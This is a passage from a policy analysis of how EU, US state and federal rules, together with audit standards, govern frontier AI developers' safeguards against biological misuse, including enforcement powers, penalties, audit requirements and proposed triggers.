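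The second exception resembles the argument Anthropic used for Claude Haiku 4.5, but with a useful restriction. A model released since the Code's publication can serve as a reference only if it has had its own full risk assessment. A developer therefore can't skip the full process for a series of models by comparing each one with the model before it.

After release, developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, again including a version with minimal safeguards. Developers normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. This limit is firmer than the one OpenAI has announced for its embedded assessors, whom it can ask to delay publication.

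The Code also formally covers both kinds of audit. Every 12 months, or sooner if something goes badly wrong, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The signatory does this assessment itself, though it may bring in outside auditors. The Code requires independent evaluation only of the model, which is a narrower task than independently judging the framework.

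### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

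With these powers, the Commission could in effect raise the safeguard level of a single model. But under the Act, it can order new safeguards only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Anthropic raised Opus 4 to ASL-3 because it could not rule the danger out, whereas the Commission would need positive grounds for concern, and biological tests seldom provide clear ones. The Commission may therefore find it hard to overrule a developer that interprets ambiguous results optimistically.

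The AI Office's first known use of the powers was limited to formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent them on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, found the requests less simple than their title suggested. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients.

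Staffing may limit the office more than its legal powers do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment, because few top experts are willing to work in government and many of those would otherwise join bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

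SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological-threat evaluations for the office as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI. Both organisations have also tested models for developers, so the regulator's check on developers' own testing is less independent than it appears.

### GovAI's study of biological risk under the Act

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that these rules leave providers considerable discretion over how to evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office.

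Companies use different methods, baselines and report formats, so the office cannot easily compare their results. They focus their evaluations on the ordinary public version of a model and test other versions, such as those for vetted researchers, less consistently. The office also knows little about what companies do when a worrying biological finding emerges, before or after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

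- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how they stand up to attack;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report uplift in a standard format.

Each of these would fill a gap in a decision that developers have already made. A standard format would have made clear what the error bands in Anthropic's planning trial meant. With a named response to CB-2, outsiders would know what to expect beyond ASL-3. Separate evaluation of trusted access would cover the users Anthropic exempts from its filters.

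The Code already covers much of this in general terms, and GovAI aims to explain how companies can meet it in practice. Some recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. A standard format would make weak evidence easier to compare but no stronger, and a company could still choose an easy test and report the results exactly as the format requires.

The Act also has a gap for specialised models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) think it desirable for the Act's systemic-risk duties to cover models like ESM3, which is trained on protein data, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. The duties apply to general-purpose models, so a tool built only for biology can fall outside them even though biological misuse is its main risk.

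### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

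These large developers must publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators and their internal governance. With each new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

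Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model can create such a risk, for example, by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The harm in this definition is far smaller than the harm developers use for their own thresholds. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as severe harm, and CB-2 concerns events on the scale of COVID-19. But the laws only require companies to assess such risks and describe how they handle them, so companies don't have to apply stronger safeguards sooner because of the lower figure.

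California's definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk under this clause on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

California's law also lets the attorney general enforce a large developer's own framework by seeking up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is only 0.2 percent of revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Europe's maximum fine for such a company is 3 percent of revenue or more.

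This arrangement rewards vague promises, because they are hard to break. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's original law also prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly independent audit. Lawmakers removed both provisions when they rewrote the law in March, and they cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

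In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risks the law covers, including biological ones, protects model weights, and responds to incidents. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy, which may go beyond legal requirements or differ from them.

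As a result, a breach of the better-known voluntary policy is not automatically a breach of the law. CB-1, CB-2 and the promise of regular risk reports are legally binding only where the compliance framework contains equivalent commitments. The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This would probably cover an honest mistake like Anthropic's February risk rating, which overlooked the contractor platforms.

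New York is still setting up its oversight. The Department of Financial Services' new office for the RAISE Act made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)). Large developers must register by 1 January, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Spangler reports that Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch". The office can make rules to implement the law, but Cooley describes the law as focused on transparency and reporting, so it is uncertain whether the office could impose a safeguard level without new legislation.

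Illinois has adopted the audit requirement that New York dropped. Its law, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They cover compliance, so an auditor could catch a company that was not running filters where it had promised them in its framework, but would have no duty to object if the company had promised too little.

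### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no law on safeguard levels, and Cooley notes that the White House has urged it to override state laws on them. On 29 September 2026 the administration announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The six companies that signed the voluntary accord agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the good question of who will audit the auditors, though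 she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments.

Five days before the accord, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that it would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that maximum rate, the total penalty for one violation would exceed California's maximum for a single violation on the fifth day.

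In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends that developers certify every year that they have followed their safety framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, test the models and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's estimate of each risk. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random.

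The certification would be a form of compliance check, while the evaluator's review would be close to an adequacy audit, because the evaluator could conclude that the risk is too high even if the company had kept every promise. Anthropic also sets out ways for a government agency to act on such a finding, from fines to a ban on releasing further models. Under one option, the agency could not rely on its own view of the risk. It could act only on dangers found in the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review, so the quality of the evaluators would matter a great deal.

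Anthropic already publishes risk reports and gives outside evaluators access, so these rules would be less of a burden for it than for some rivals. That gives it a reason to favour them but doesn't make them bad rules. The proposed definition of a critical safety incident is a more serious weakness, because it requires theft or tampering with a model's weights, actual harm, or certain misbehaviour by a model. The eleven months in which the contractor platforms had no biology filters would not seem to qualify, since Anthropic found no harm. The European Code, by contrast, requires a developer to update its Model Report when something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

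SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that no rule makes developers act on what auditors find. It suggests that the federal government require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted to testing and fixed the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. The government could set this purchasing condition without regulating every model on the market, but the condition would not reach developers that do no federal business. SecureBio performs such evaluations and would probably gain work from the plan.

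### The case for fixed triggers

Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that governments should decide in advance which events will lead to which actions. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, a trigger that guarded against both complacency and false alarms. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting.

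He proposes three triggers for AI. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require it. The second is an order for a worrying AI-designed genetic sequence, placed with a DNA supplier or run through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He pairs these triggers with independent red-teaming before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories.

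All three triggers concern the step from written advice to physical work, where the evidence from novices is weakest, so they address the right uncertainty. Pairing them with red-teaming and tracing is less convincing, because these are mainly ways to find out whether a trigger has occurred and so have to be in place beforehand. In the bird flu case, by contrast, the trigger would have set off a response, including billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. Panjabi doesn't say what should happen to a model once it has helped a novice get past a problem that would normally need an expert, which is what a safeguard level is supposed to settle.

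Anthropic's trouble with tests specified in advance also suggests caution about fixed triggers. Bird flu had a good trigger because epidemiologists know what the start of a pandemic looks like, but nobody has seen an AI-enabled attack.

### Technical standards and levels of assurance

Technical standards are voluntary, but laws can give them legal weight. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The European Code defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept, so these companies help set the standard they are judged by. The Code limits this influence by often requiring the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

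The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, is more relevant here. In it, NIST advises developers to work out how a model could help an attacker, set their own limit on acceptable risk, and test the model and its safeguards before release. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on biological thresholds and outside assessments is more specific, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to follow it.

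International bodies have concentrated on how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and accredited auditors can certify that the company meets them. A companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers, which partly answers Desai's question about who checks the auditors. A certificate shows that a company has a process for handling risk, but not that CB-1 is in the right place or that a classifier guard works.

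In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed a standard closer to what biological risk requires. Developers would report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how much the model then helps them. They would report this for each major way they offer the model, because the same model may have strong filters on one platform and weak ones on another. GovAI also proposed stronger safeguards for models that give attackers more help, even within a single risk tier. That would help with OpenAI's High classification, which covers both its most powerful model and a small, cheap one.

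In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, and colleagues address the quality of audits. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, so it covers both compliance and adequacy. Auditors would need secure access to confidential information because a company's public documents leave out too much.

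Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels require deeper access and more independent checking. At the fourth, auditors would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. They recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The methods needed for the highest levels do not yet exist.

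An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in a finding, not how safe the company's practices are. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, or that it has fully complied with a weak policy. An auditor with better access might have found the contractor gap. Deciding whether a given amount of uplift calls for ASL-3 or something stronger is harder because NIST and ISO have published no standard for it. Even an auditor with full access would have to rely on the developer's threshold or defend one of their own.
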